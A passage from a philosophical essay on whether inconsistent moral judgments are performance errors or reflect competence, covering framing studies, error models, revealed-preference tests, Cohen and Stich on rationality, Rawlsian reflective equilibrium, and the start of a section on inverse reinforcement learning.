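| Self-interest (settling a lawsuit) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Inexperience (order of trolley cases) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Haste or distraction (sacrificing one for several) | Yes | Yes | No | No sign of it |
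| Neglect of the rescue (switch after footbridge) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unknown |
| Attitude to losses (disease problem) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |

The best moral example therefore involves a familiar bias that most people would disown. The trolley and disease problems supply much of the evidence of inconsistency, but they are weaker examples, mainly because nobody has found a condition in which the conflicting judgments become consistent.

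### When reflection creates a new judgment

Suppose Anna thinks about the nurse for a week and always says afterwards that the nurse may break her promise. Reflection may have removed whatever interfered on Thursday, in which case her competence permitted breaking the promise all along. But she may have had no settled view until she worked one out. Crossing out clauses adds nothing to the sentence about the mouse, whereas moral reflection usually adds arguments, comparisons with other cases and a wish to be consistent. Any of these could give her a verdict she didn't have before.

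It can be unclear whether an experimenter has removed an influence or added one. Unger claimed that people would no longer condemn pushing a heavy person in front of a train if the story also contained further, irrelevant options. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* tested this on laypeople and moral philosophers, and the extra options did raise ratings of the push. Unger thought that the extra options stop readers from wrongly seeing the heavy person as unconnected to the people in danger. A critic could reply that they distract readers from what is wrong with pushing someone to their death. Both explanations fit the ratings, so other evidence is needed to choose between them.

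People may also reason backwards from verdicts to principles, which would explain why the order of the cases affected philosophers' endorsement of double effect in the 2012 experiment. According to *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, 62 percent of those who read the switch case before the push endorsed it, compared with 46 percent of those who read the push first. When the experimenters also arranged a pair of cases about luck to encourage or discourage such distinctions, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. If philosophers choose principles to fit their verdicts, agreement between the two does not show that the principles produced the verdicts.

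This result is less secure than the order effect on verdicts. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers endorsed double effect at about the same rate in both orders (59 and 62 percent). But only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to rule out an effect of the original size. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that philosophers' views about harming someone face to face depended on whether they had read about the push or the trapdoor.

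A stable opinion could have begun as an order effect. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, in a comment on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, suggests that this may have happened with loop cases like Ned's. Philosophers first encountered such a case alongside the switch case, and most came to think that turning the trolley was permissible. Otsuka showed his students a loop case after the footbridge case instead, and most of those who gave an opinion said that turning it was impermissible. In the same discussion, Schwitzgebel says that he and Cushman found no strong link in published papers between the order in which philosophers present the cases and the views they defend. He adds that warning philosophers about order effects might make them more anxious to be consistent, and so strengthen the effects.

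One way to test whether Anna already held the view behind her new verdict is to vary where her reflection starts. If people like her reach the same verdict whichever case or argument they consider first, the verdict doesn't depend on the order. But that doesn't show they held the view all along, because people can also converge on a new belief. Everyone who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ends up believing it, including those who had never wondered about it or had assumed the opposite.

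Linguists have this further evidence for nested clauses. They can use judgments about simpler sentences to work out what the sentence about the mouse should mean before anyone analyzes it on paper. The equivalent for Anna would be to use her steady verdicts on easier cases about promises and rescues to predict where a week's reflection will lead her. If several different predictions fit those verdicts equally well, her final answer may be good, but it is not evidence that her competence already contained it on Monday.

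## What repeated questions and coherence tests can separate from error

Researchers have to know which of Anna's verdicts are steady before they can use those verdicts to predict anything. They can't find out by asking each question once, because a slip and a settled view look the same on a form. They can repeat the questions and use the disagreements between her answers to estimate how many were slips. They can also ask a long series of related questions and check whether her answers contradict one another.

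### One question asked twice

The true-and-error model estimates people's underlying answers and their error rate separately. It goes back to a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on preference reversals, and psychologists have since developed it for choices between gambles. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) describes the simplest case, in which people answer the same two-option question twice.

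Suppose that researchers ask a large group whether the nurse may break her promise, and ask again later in the same session, after many other questions. Each person's underlying answer stays the same throughout the session, and for a share *p* of the group it is yes. Each time, everyone has the same probability *e* of reporting the opposite of their underlying answer, and an error the first time doesn't change the probability of an error the second time.

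Someone whose underlying answer is yes says yes twice if she avoids error both times, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)². Someone whose underlying answer is no says yes twice only if she errs both times, which has a probability of *e*². Anyone who errs exactly once gives two different answers. The model therefore predicts these shares:

- Yes twice: *p*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *p*)*e*²
- One yes and one no: 2*e*(1 − *e*)
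- No twice: *pe*² + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)²

The second formula doesn't contain *p*, so we can estimate the error rate from the switches alone. Suppose that 46 percent say yes twice, 32 percent switch and 22 percent say no twice. Then 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.32, which gives *e* = 0.2. The first formula then becomes 0.04 + 0.6*p* = 0.46, so *p* = 0.7. Under the model, 70 percent of people have yes as their underlying answer, although only 62 percent of all the answers were yes (46 plus half of 32).

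This estimate is for the group, and it helps much less with individuals. Someone who said yes twice has a 97 percent chance of having yes as her underlying answer. If Anna is among the 32 percent who switched, her two answers cancel out, and the chance is 70 percent, the same as for a member of the group who hasn't answered.

The model can also turn out to be wrong. It implies that switches from yes to no are as common as switches from no to yes, so each should account for 16 percent of people in the example. If 25 percent had switched to no and only 7 percent to yes, random error could not explain all the switching. People might have learned something from the questions in between.

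### The mirror solution

The equation 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.32 has a second solution, *e* = 0.8, for which *p* is 0.3 and the three formulas again give 46, 32 and 22 percent. If *e* is 0.2, most people think that the nurse may break her promise, and everyone misreports their view one time in five. If *e* is 0.8, most people think that she may not, and everyone misreports their view four times in five. Repeating the question more often would not show which solution is right, because both predict the same pattern of answers for any number of repetitions.

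Birnbaum therefore assumes that people err less than half the time. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) makes a similar assumption in proving that an observer can recover someone's preferences from enough error-prone choices.

The assumption is safe for slips. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, remarks that people who erred more than half the time would have to be liars. But not every performance error is a slip. Most speakers reject the sentence about the mouse when they first hear it, and many would reject it again an hour later. A researcher who equated their underlying answers, in the model's sense, with their competence would conclude that English grammar forbids the sentence. Unger also claims that most people misjudge the charity letter. If we equate underlying answers with competence, we reject his explanation before looking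 at any evidence.

### What two answers leave open

People whose underlying answer is yes may err more or less often than people whose underlying answer is no. Two answers from each person are too few to estimate both error rates and *p*. In the example, 84 percent of people might have the underlying answer yes and misreport it 26 percent of the time, while the others never err. Or only 34 percent might have the underlying answer yes and never err, while the others err 42 percent of the time. Both possibilities, and a range of combinations between them, fit the figures of 46, 32 and 22 percent, so we can't even tell whether most people's underlying answer is yes or no. A third answer from each person would provide the extra equation needed to estimate all three quantities.

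Some people may have no underlying answer. Suppose that 30 percent always say yes, 6 percent always say no, and the other 64 percent in effect toss a coin each time. If everyone is asked twice, a quarter of the coin-tossers will say yes both times, a quarter will say no both times, and half will switch. Overall, 46 percent will again say yes twice, 32 percent will switch, and 22 percent will say no twice. Asking four times would distinguish this case from one in which everyone has an underlying answer and errs a fifth of the time. 24 percent of people would split their answers evenly in the first case, compared with 15 percent in the second.

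One of Birnbaum's hypothetical tables is harder to interpret. In it, 36 percent choose option B twice, 16 percent choose option A twice, and 48 percent switch. Everyone may prefer B and err 40 percent of the time, or nobody may have a preference and each person may pick B with a probability of 60 percent each time. Both explanations fit these figures, and they would predict the same results however many times the question was repeated. Repeated questions therefore can't always distinguish a noisy competence from constructed judgments.

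### Sessions on different days

Anna gave her verdicts on different days, so her underlying answer may have changed in between. Researchers can check for such changes by asking a person the same question twice in each of many sessions. Birnbaum imagines someone who chooses A both times in each of the first 8 sessions and B both times in each of the next 12. If this person had picked B at random 60 percent of the time, the two answers should have differed in about half the sessions, but they never did. The person's preference changed, and there is no sign of error. Some real participants have come close to this pattern, reversing all 20 of their choices between one block of questions and another.

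*The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020) describes this version as a way to estimate how much of the time a person truly holds a given set of preferences. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) also models how the underlying preferences change over time.

If Anna said yes twice on Monday and no twice on Thursday, and showed a similar pattern in other weeks, noise would not explain her inconsistency well. Interference or learning still could, since anger can last all day and she may have learned something between sessions. She might also construct a verdict when she first reads the case, then repeat it from memory. This is a bigger problem here than with gambles, because a story about a dying patient is easier to recognize than a list of prizes. The gap of about a week between rounds in the dilemma study reduced this problem, but the switches it recorded may include both errors and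 real changes of mind.

### A second wording

Suppose that a second group, similar to the first, also answers the question about the nurse twice. The first group's wording emphasized the five patients she would save, and the second group's wording emphasizes the patient she would let die.

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Yes twice | 46% | 28% |
| One yes and one no | 32% | 32% |
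| No twice | 22% | 40% |
| Yes, as a share of all answers | 62% | 44% |
| Estimated error rate (*e*) | 20% | 20% |
| Estimated share whose underlying answer is yes (*p*) | 70% | 40% |

The wording changes the answers people gave by 18 percentage points, but changes their estimated underlying answers by 30 points. Errors move both groups' answers towards an even split, so the framing effect looks smaller than it is.

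At least 30 percent of people, then, would have one stable answer under the first wording and the opposite answer under the second. Repetition has removed the random errors, but it can't show which of the two stable answers comes from their competence. An interfering factor such as a misleading description can also affect both of a person's answers to a repeated question in the same way. It doesn't make the person switch answers, so the model counts its influence as part of the underlying answer.

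Birnbaum warns that a "true" preference in this sense need not be correct, or hold in other contexts. In his own experiment, he twice offered 220 students a choice between two gambles on the colour of a marble. The first paid $10 for red, $9 for white and $8 for blue, and the second paid $8 whatever the colour. The first is never worse and usually better, yet 34 students chose the second both times. After correcting for random error, Birnbaum estimated that 18 percent of the students truly preferred the second. Among the 89 students who usually favoured guaranteed amounts in other choices, the estimate was 45 percent.

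Birnbaum suspects that these students were looking for the safe option without comparing the prizes colour by colour. When the safe option was also the better one, far fewer of them chose the worse gamble. He doesn't assume that they would stand by their choice if someone pointed out the mistake. The students who answered other questions most consistently were no less likely to make this mistake. Their preference looks very much like a performance error, even though it was stable.

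### The consistency axiom

Economists similarly can't observe shoppers' preferences directly, but they can check whether a shopper's purchases contradict one another. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she shows that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper and she always prefers more to less, she must like the first strictly more, because she could have bought the cheaper basket and something extra.

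*The Neural Computation of Inconsistent Choice Behavior* gives the exact condition for consistent choices, though the idea is older. If a shopper buys basket *x* at prices *q*, she reveals that she considers *x* at least as good as any basket *y* that costs no more (*q*·*y* ≤ *q*·*x*). If one purchase reveals that *x* is at least as good as *y*, and another that *y* is at least as good as *z*, then the two form a chain showing that *x* is at least as good as *z*. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that when a chain of purchases leads from *x* to *z*, she never buys *z* at prices where *x* would have cost less.

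*The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* credits Afriat with the theorem that purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when some well-behaved measure of value would explain them all. "Well-behaved" means continuous, rising with the amount of every good, and concave, so that extra units of a good never become more valuable as the shopper gets more of it. The theorem puts no other limit on what she values.

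### Civilians and soldiers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied the axiom to moral judgments. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. The country can bomb enemy civilians, which makes the enemy surrender sooner, saving soldiers on both sides. In the opening example, 6 million soldiers will die if it bombs nobody, and none will die if it kills 4 million civilians. It can also kill any number in between, and each civilian death saves one and a half soldiers. Civilians' and soldiers' lives take the place of goods, and the number of soldiers who die for each civilian spared takes the place of a price.

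Suppose that a participant says it is right to kill all 4 million civilians and save all 6 million soldiers, rather than spare 2 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers. In another scenario, killing 2 million civilians would save all 7 million soldiers at risk, but she says it is right to spare the civilians and save no soldiers. Her first judgment implies that saving 6 million soldiers is better than sparing 2 million civilians, since she preferred it even when the alternative also saved 3 million soldiers. Her second implies the reverse, since she preferred sparing 2 million civilians even to saving 7 million soldiers. No single way of valuing the two kinds of lives could produce both judgments, so she has violated the axiom.

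Participants judged 21 such scenarios in random order, and then judged them all again with one fact changed. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues call these versions "frames", but they describe different facts, so a person could answer them differently without being inconsistent.

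Most participants (71 percent) chose a compromise at least once, killing some of the civilians to save some of the soldiers. The table compares the participants' answers in the baseline version with simulated ones. The maximum number of violations was 152.

| Baseline version | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
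| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer from a randomly chosen participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: perfectly consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The participants who compromised provide the best evidence. Someone who always gives the same extreme answer, such as "never bomb civilians", can't violate the axiom, so her perfect score means little. Participants who compromised had many chances to contradict themselves, yet they did better than simulated people who made a single slip.

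Guzmán and colleagues argue that people can weigh conflicting values against each other and settle on whichever available option seems most right. If so, Anna's principle about promises could conflict with her principle about saving lives, and she could still have a verdict on the nurse. She might waver only because the two options come out nearly equal, so that a small slip can change her answer.

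Guzmán and colleagues also see their results as evidence against Greene's earlier suggestion that people can't weigh their emotional aversion to harming an innocent person against anything else. Greene replied that his dual-process theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that this misses the main point, because his theory includes no process that would keep the compromises consistent with one another.

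Guzmán and colleagues are right that consistency needs explaining, but the explanation could be simpler than a system that weighs values. Someone could always spare half the civilians and save half the soldiers. Wherever an exact halfway point is available, this rule picks the option with the largest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, so its choices satisfy the axiom. This contradicts the researchers' claim that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that do so. The average participant was more responsive to the trade-off than this rule, saving a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, but some individuals may still have used a crude rule.

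### Coherent and distorted judgments

Even if participants weighed the lives, consistency shows only that they kept the same weights throughout. Guzmán and colleagues used the average answers to estimate the weight of civilians' lives on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally. The weight was 0.61 in the baseline version, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Among the people whose judgments changed between versions, 49 percent had no consistency violations in either version, and 86 percent had seven or fewer in each.

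Here the weights changed for a reason that many people would accept. But if participants had instead watched a harrowing film about an air raid, and it had raised the weight of civilians' lives from 0.61 to 0.80, their answers could have been just as coherent. An interfering factor produces contradictions if it comes and goes during the questions, but not if it changes the weights once and then stays constant.

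Studies of choices outside morality suggest that this can happen. *Sleepiness, choice consistency, and risk preferences* randomly assigned people to sessions at a time of day that did or didn't suit them. Those at the wrong time of day were about as consistent as the others but tended to make riskier choices. Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar…*, found that bar patrons well over the legal limit for driving satisfied the axiom about as often as sober ones. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* found no significant effect of hunger on consistency either. Tiredness and drink are the sort of factors people blame for performance errors, but these choices concerned money or risk, and moral judgments may be affected differently.

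An agent can pass the test without a complex mind or decent values. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms also choose as if they were maximizing utility. The man who gives no weight to anyone outside his clan would pass easily if the scenarios set his clan against strangers, because he would always give the same extreme answer.

Failing the test is more informative, since it shows that no single set of weights produced all the answers, but it doesn't show which answer is mistaken. The participant who first sacrificed the civilians and then the soldiers could restore consistency by giving up either judgment. Her other 19 answers might favour one of the two, but only if we assume that whatever distorted her judgment did not also distort most of those answers.

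Guzmán and colleagues described every option in terms of deaths, and participants answered all the questions in one sitting of about 15 minutes. The results therefore don't show whether people would use the same weights a week later or if the options were described in terms of lives saved. An experimenter could give the same people all 21 scenarios in both wordings. If a person's answers were consistent within each wording but contradictory when combined, that person would have two coherent sets of judgments about the same facts, and the axiom would give no reason to prefer either.

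## Whether an underlying competence is also correct

Suppose researchers established that Anna's competence permits the nurse to break her promise. Thursday's verdict, that the nurse must keep it, would then be a performance error, which is a fact about Anna's mind and what interfered with it. The verdict could still be right, because its correctness depends on what a nurse owes her patients.

In grammar, it is hard to separate what speakers' underlying competence is from whether it is correct. If a sentence breaks rules that all speakers of a language have mastered, there is little room to argue that it is a proper sentence of that language. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that reasoning is similar, and that a person's underlying competence cannot be at fault. If his argument works for reasoning, it may also work for morality.

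### Cohen's argument

Cohen was responding to experiments that seemed to show that people are systematically irrational. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, he complained that research on the subject had become entangled in "a web of paradox". One of the experiments was the selection task. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) describes several versions of it. In one, participants see four envelopes, showing a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. They must say which ones to turn over to find out whether every envelope with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

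The answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose the vowel and the even number, or just the vowel. In one group of 128 university students, only five solved a task of this kind. In a similar task, experimenters uncovered a rule-breaking card that participants had ignored. Many agreed that this card made the rule false, but still insisted they had not needed to see it.

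Cohen accepted that people make such mistakes, but held that they are all performance errors. His argument, as Stich presents it, starts from the way we justify a standard of good reasoning. We begin with intuitions, which Cohen defined as "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge that something is so. We then look for the simplest set of principles that entails most of them. A few exceptions don't matter, just as physicists accept that real gases depart slightly from the ideal gas laws. The argument then runs as follows:

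1. The correct standards of reasoning are the principles that best systematize people's intuitions about particular inferences.
2. A theory of people's reasoning competence consists of the principles that best systematize the same intuitions.
3. So the correct standards and the competence are the same.
4. So the competence cannot be faulty, and every error in reasoning is a performance error.

Cohen argued that psychologists could not discover a mismatch between people's competence and the standards, because a different competence would produce different intuitions, and we would then have to revise the standards to fit them. He described the competence as an ability to form intuitive judgments about right and wrong, as well as about logic and probability. On his view, then, Anna's moral competence could not be wrong about the nurse.

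Some results of the selection task fit this view well. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 participants gave the right answer. Perhaps they understood conditional rules all along, and the letters and numbers in the abstract version interfered. But their competence may have covered only familiar rules, in which case the usual wrong answers to the abstract version would not be performance errors.

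### People with different competences

Cohen's first premise raises the question of whose intuitions determine the standards of reasoning. Stich points out that a Frenchman and a Korean have very different linguistic competences, and asks why people's competences for reasoning shouldn't differ too. The only answer he finds in Cohen is a brief suggestion that this competence may be innate. Stich thinks only evidence about people's intuitions and practice could settle whether reasoning competences differ. If they do, Cohen's method yields more than one set of standards. Two people who disagree about whether a conclusion follows can't both be right, whereas nobody has to decide whether French or Korean is correct.

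Cohen could say that each person's own competence is correct for that person, or that the majority's competence is correct for everyone. Stich rejects both answers. He argues that if someone's competence leads to a stupid inference, the competence is stupid too, at least in that respect. His example against the second answer is regression to the mean. A student who does exceptionally well in one exam will probably do less well in the next, because luck usually contributes to an exceptional result. Most people seem to overlook this. If their competence is the reason, the second answer implies that they are right to overlook it, even though their predictions for such students will keep turning out too high.

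Stich thinks experiments like the selection task make it very plausible that people's competences differ. This is his weakest point against Cohen, who would say that the participants share a sound competence and differ only in performance. The regression example avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on any difference between people. Even if everyone shared a competence that ignored regression, their predictions would still be too high.

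Stich himself, with the psychologist Richard Nisbett, proposed that we judge an inference by the principles that experts accept in reflective equilibrium. Sensible people stop trusting their intuitions about regression when they learn that statisticians reject them. But anyone can test a statistician's expertise by comparing her predictions with the next set of exam results. Moral expertise has no such test, because we could identify moral experts by their good verdicts only if we already knew which verdicts were good. Philosophers' training does not even prevent the order of trolley cases from influencing their verdicts.

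### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

Cohen's second premise also has a problem, because a theory of competence has to explain what causes people's judgments. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Stich cites, held that we should attribute a system of logic to someone only if that logic, combined with independently supported theories of whatever else affects her thinking and behaviour, explains them best. Stich adds that such evidence could lead us to attribute a peculiar or faulty logic to someone. A theory of good reasoning doesn't have to explain anyone's thinking, so it is unclear why it should always have the same content as a theory of competence.

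They are even less likely to match if people change their minds while they look for the standards. Rawls distinguished two kinds of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice*, and named them narrow and wide in *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1975). In the narrow kind, a person considers only principles that already fit her judgments fairly well, and smooths out the irregularities. In the wide kind, she considers every set of principles she might plausibly adopt, along with the philosophical arguments for each. Her sense of justice may then "undergo a radical shift". Rawls thought moral philosophy was concerned with the wide kind.

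Anna might reach narrow equilibrium by settling on a rule that a promise may be broken only when several lives are at stake. To reach wide equilibrium, she would also have to take seriously the views that promises matter only for their consequences and that one must never break them. She might end up with a principle she would have found outrageous on Monday.

In *Without Good Reason* (1996), the philosopher Edward Stein used this distinction against Cohen. Standards reached in narrow equilibrium may well match people's competence, but they could also preserve people's mistakes, since nothing has challenged the intuitions behind them. Standards reached in wide equilibrium have a better claim to be correct, but they may no longer describe the competence that people started with. Neither kind of equilibrium makes both of Cohen's premises plausible. Cohen defines intuitions as "untutored", which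 suggests that he means narrow equilibrium, and in that case his first premise is the weak one.

Wesley Buckwalter and Stich suggested in *Competence, Reflective Equilibrium, and Dual-System Theories* (2011) that theories with two systems of thought may help answer arguments like Cohen's. Suppose that one system quickly picks the vowel and the even number, and a slower one picks the vowel and the odd number. A complete description of the person's competence would include both. Good standards would have to endorse one answer and reject the other, and we cannot tell which from the fact that she has both systems. Cohen could reply that only one system is her competence, but he would then have to justify that choice without assuming which answer is right.

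### Whether agreement can settle what is wrong

Nagel objected in 1973 that agreement can settle what English is but not what is wrong. Mikhail's reply that linguists overrule speakers too does not fully answer this objection. Linguists overrule speakers' reactions to a sentence by appealing to the speakers' own grammar. No linguist would conclude that the rules all English speakers have mastered are bad English. But people who campaigned against slavery could claim that the moral principles of most of their neighbours were wrong, not just badly applied.

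The philosopher R. M. Hare made a related complaint, which Prevett (1990) quotes in *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics*. Hare thought it proper to test a grammar against what people say when they speak carefully. But he argued that a moral theory tested against people's actual moral judgments can only be an anthropological theory about what people think we ought to do, not a theory about what we ought to do.

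Prevett replies that the evidence for a theory need not be its subject. Cohen made the same point by comparison with physics, which relies on meter readings but is not a theory about them. This answers Hare's claim that such a theory can only be anthropology, but it doesn't explain why moral judgments are good evidence of what is right. Physicists, by contrast, can explain why a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, and they can compare one thermometer with another of a different design.

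Prevett thinks that linguistics is a helpful model because linguists trust judgments that are neither observations nor the opinions of trained experts. If they can do this, moral philosophers may not need to suppose that we have a special organ for perceiving right and wrong. However, linguists trust speakers because the speakers' mastery of English is what makes a sentence English, and if Nagel is right, this reason does not carry over to morality.

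Peter Singer went further in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), suggesting that many of our particular moral judgments may derive from religions we have abandoned, warped attitudes to sex, or customs that once helped a group survive. He preferred to set these judgments aside and start again from axioms that are as close as possible to self-evident. But this approach still relies on judging which axioms are self-evident, and those judgments may also have disreputable origins. Singer nevertheless identified a kind of fault that Cohen's view leaves no room for. If an abandoned religion shaped people's principles themselves, their judgments could be mistaken even when nothing interfered with them.

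### Rearranged prejudices

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt objected that coherence adds nothing to a set of moral beliefs if we had no reason to trust them in the first place. A person who adjusts her principles and judgments until they agree may just have rearranged her prejudices. Norman Daniels defended reflective equilibrium but thought the narrow kind was open to this charge. He also thought the comparison with linguistics encouraged it, because the comparison put too little pressure on people to revise their moral beliefs.

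For Daniels, a narrow equilibrium consists of a person's considered judgments and the principles that systematize them. A wide equilibrium adds the background theories that support those principles over their rivals, including theories of what a person is, how societies work and what role morality plays in them. Daniels required that these theories do more than restate the same considered judgments. For example, Anna might defend a strict rule about promises by claiming that patients would avoid hospitals whose nurses sometimes broke their word. If patients turned out not to care, she would have a reason, independent of her feelings about promises, to reconsider the rule.

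Prevett answers that Daniels underestimates how far the linguistic model lets us revise moral beliefs. Linguists already use independent theories of distortion to reject some judgments, and she argues that moral judgments are especially prone to distortion because they can affect our interests, our self-esteem and our sense of security. Well-supported theories of these distortions could therefore justify many revisions and increase agreement. The lawsuit over the injured motorcyclist, where self-interest led people to disagree more about what was fair, is a good example.

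This reply works against prejudices that interfere with a person's principles, but not against prejudices that are part of those principles. Correcting for distortion brings her judgments closer to her competence, so if Brandt's worry is about the competence itself, even a perfect theory of distortion would not remove it.

Mikhail accuses Daniels of changing the subject. He argues that, for Rawls, both kinds of equilibrium are states we reach while studying an aspect of human psychology, where the theorist observes which principles people would accept. On his account, Daniels removed the psychology from his definition of wide equilibrium, then concluded that it has little in common with linguistics. Mikhail supports this reading with several passages from Rawls, and he may well be right about what Rawls meant. But this doesn't answer Brandt's objection, because an observer could find that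 people's prejudices survive all the arguments they hear.

### A presumption in favour of competence

Mikhail replies more directly to the critics that the same principles can both describe people's sense of justice and be justified. He notes that Rawls referred readers to Goodman, who thought philosophers should stop sharply distinguishing between justifying induction and describing how people ordinarily practise it. So Rawls did not contradict himself when he offered his principles of justice both as the right ones and as a description of our sense of justice. But the critics can accept that principles may be both and still ask for a reason to think that Rawls's are.

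Mikhail finds one such reason in Rawls's doctoral dissertation and in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. According to Mikhail, Rawls took the descriptive question first and assumed that its answer was also a presumptive answer to the normative question, because it explained considered judgments, which people make in conditions that favour good judgment. Similarly, if a careful witness had a clear view and no reason to lie, we accept her account unless someone gives us a reason to doubt it.

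A presumption of this kind is more plausible than Cohen's conclusion because it is weaker. It only requires critics to produce evidence against the competence, whereas Cohen's argument doesn't allow for any such evidence. Mikhail adds that a moral theory can at best be better than its alternatives, and that "it takes a theory to beat a theory". This is fair if the question is which complete theory to adopt. But Anna could have good reason to think that a principle is unjust without having a complete theory to replace it.

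By the time of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls went beyond description and asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, place in society or idea of a good life. He called this imagined situation the original position. He argued that his principles are justified because people would choose them in a fair situation, and because they fit our considered judgments. Mikhail acknowledges that nothing in linguistics or in the study of induction clearly corresponds to the argument about what people would choose. That argument gives Rawls a much better answer to Nagel, but it does so by adding a requirement that an accurate description of people's competence does not meet by itself.

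### A competence that favours one's own group

We can test all these views on the man whose principles give no weight to anyone outside his clan. Suppose he hears that a ferryman left five strangers to drown because rescuing them would have made a clansman late for dinner. Even when nothing interferes with his judgment, he says the ferryman did nothing wrong, and everyone else in the clan agrees. His judgment is plainly unjust, though it involves no performance error.

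Cohen's first premise, applied to the clan, implies that the clan's intuitions determine the correct standards. If so, the judgment is also correct, and a clanswoman who protested on behalf of the strangers would be mistaken, unless her protest showed that the clan's competence contained a principle the others had overlooked. A relativist could say that the judgment is correct for the clan and incorrect for the strangers. But the strangers think that the ferryman wronged them and that the clan is mistaken to deny it, which is more than reporting that they have different principles.

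Whether Mikhail's presumption extends to this judgment depends on what we require of a considered judgment. Rawls would have excluded it in 1951, because he required competent judges to be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. According to Martin, Mikhail requires considered judgments to be impartial. If this only means that the judge has no personal stake, the clansman's judgment qualifies, and we have a presumption in favour of something unjust. If it means that the judge gives everyone's interests equal weight, the judgment does not qualify. But we would then be excluding it on moral grounds, and a theory built on the remaining judgments would not describe the clansman's competence.

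Rawls's original position offers a different way to criticize the clan. Behind the veil of ignorance, its members would not know which clan they belonged to, so they would be foolish to choose a principle that gave outsiders no weight. But Rawls also allows people to reject a description of the original position if it leads to principles that conflict with their firmest convictions, such as the conviction that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. The clan could likewise reject the veil of ignorance, arguing that no sensible person would forget his own clan when deciding what is just.

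Wide reflective equilibrium might still change their minds. Someone could point out to the man that he did not choose his clan, or that strangers fear drowning as much as his cousins do. If he then condemned the ferryman, his new judgment would be better than the old one, even though no interfering factor had distorted the old one. Stich expects that people can improve their reasoning competence through education and practice, and perhaps the man would have improved his moral competence in the same way. But he might also hear every argument and not change his mind.

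Showing that the partiality is innate would not establish that it is correct. Stich discusses experiments by John Garcia in which rats ate food with a distinctive flavour and then received radiation that made them ill. The rats avoided the flavour afterwards, even if the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The food had not caused the illness, but natural selection can favour a strategy like this even if it is usually wrong, because avoiding a harmless food does a rat much less harm than eating a poisonous one. Selection could likewise have favoured partiality towards one's own group because it helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not it was fair to anyone else.

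Some partiality may still be justified. Many people think that a mother may save her own child before a stranger's, and they may be right. To find out, we need to ask what could justify her preference and whether the same reasons would excuse the ferryman. We could accurately describe how people distinguish acceptable from unacceptable partiality without knowing whether they do so correctly. Removing performance errors could even make the clansman's judgments worse. If he pities strangers only when he is exhausted, rest would bring his judgments back into line with his competence, and he would stop pitying them.

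## Why behaviour alone cannot tell a value learner which judgments are errors

To establish that the clansman's pity for strangers is a performance error, an observer would have to work out his principles from what he says and does. A value learner is an AI system with a similar task. It infers what people value from their choices or judgments, usually so that it can act on those values. Engineers want such systems because many people can demonstrate a task like driving a car, but few can write down everything that matters in it.

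A value learner infers a reward function, which represents what a person values in numbers. Anna's might give 3 to saving the five patients and 1 to keeping the promise. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 intended the inverse method for modelling how humans and animals learn and for giving artificial agents goals.

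We cannot infer a person's values from a choice alone. If Anna sides with the five, and we assume that she always picks what she values most, then she values saving them more than keeping the promise. If we assume that she always picks what she values least, then she values keeping the promise more. If she tossed a coin, we can infer nothing about her values from the choice. A value learner therefore needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's values lead to choices, including mistaken ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how values lead to choices would answer many of the main questions in psychology and AI. In practice, most value learners use a very simple choice model.

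### The exponential choice model

In the usual model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(*β* × reward). For two options A and B, with rewards *R*(A) and *R*(B), this gives:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*R*(A) − *R*(B))))

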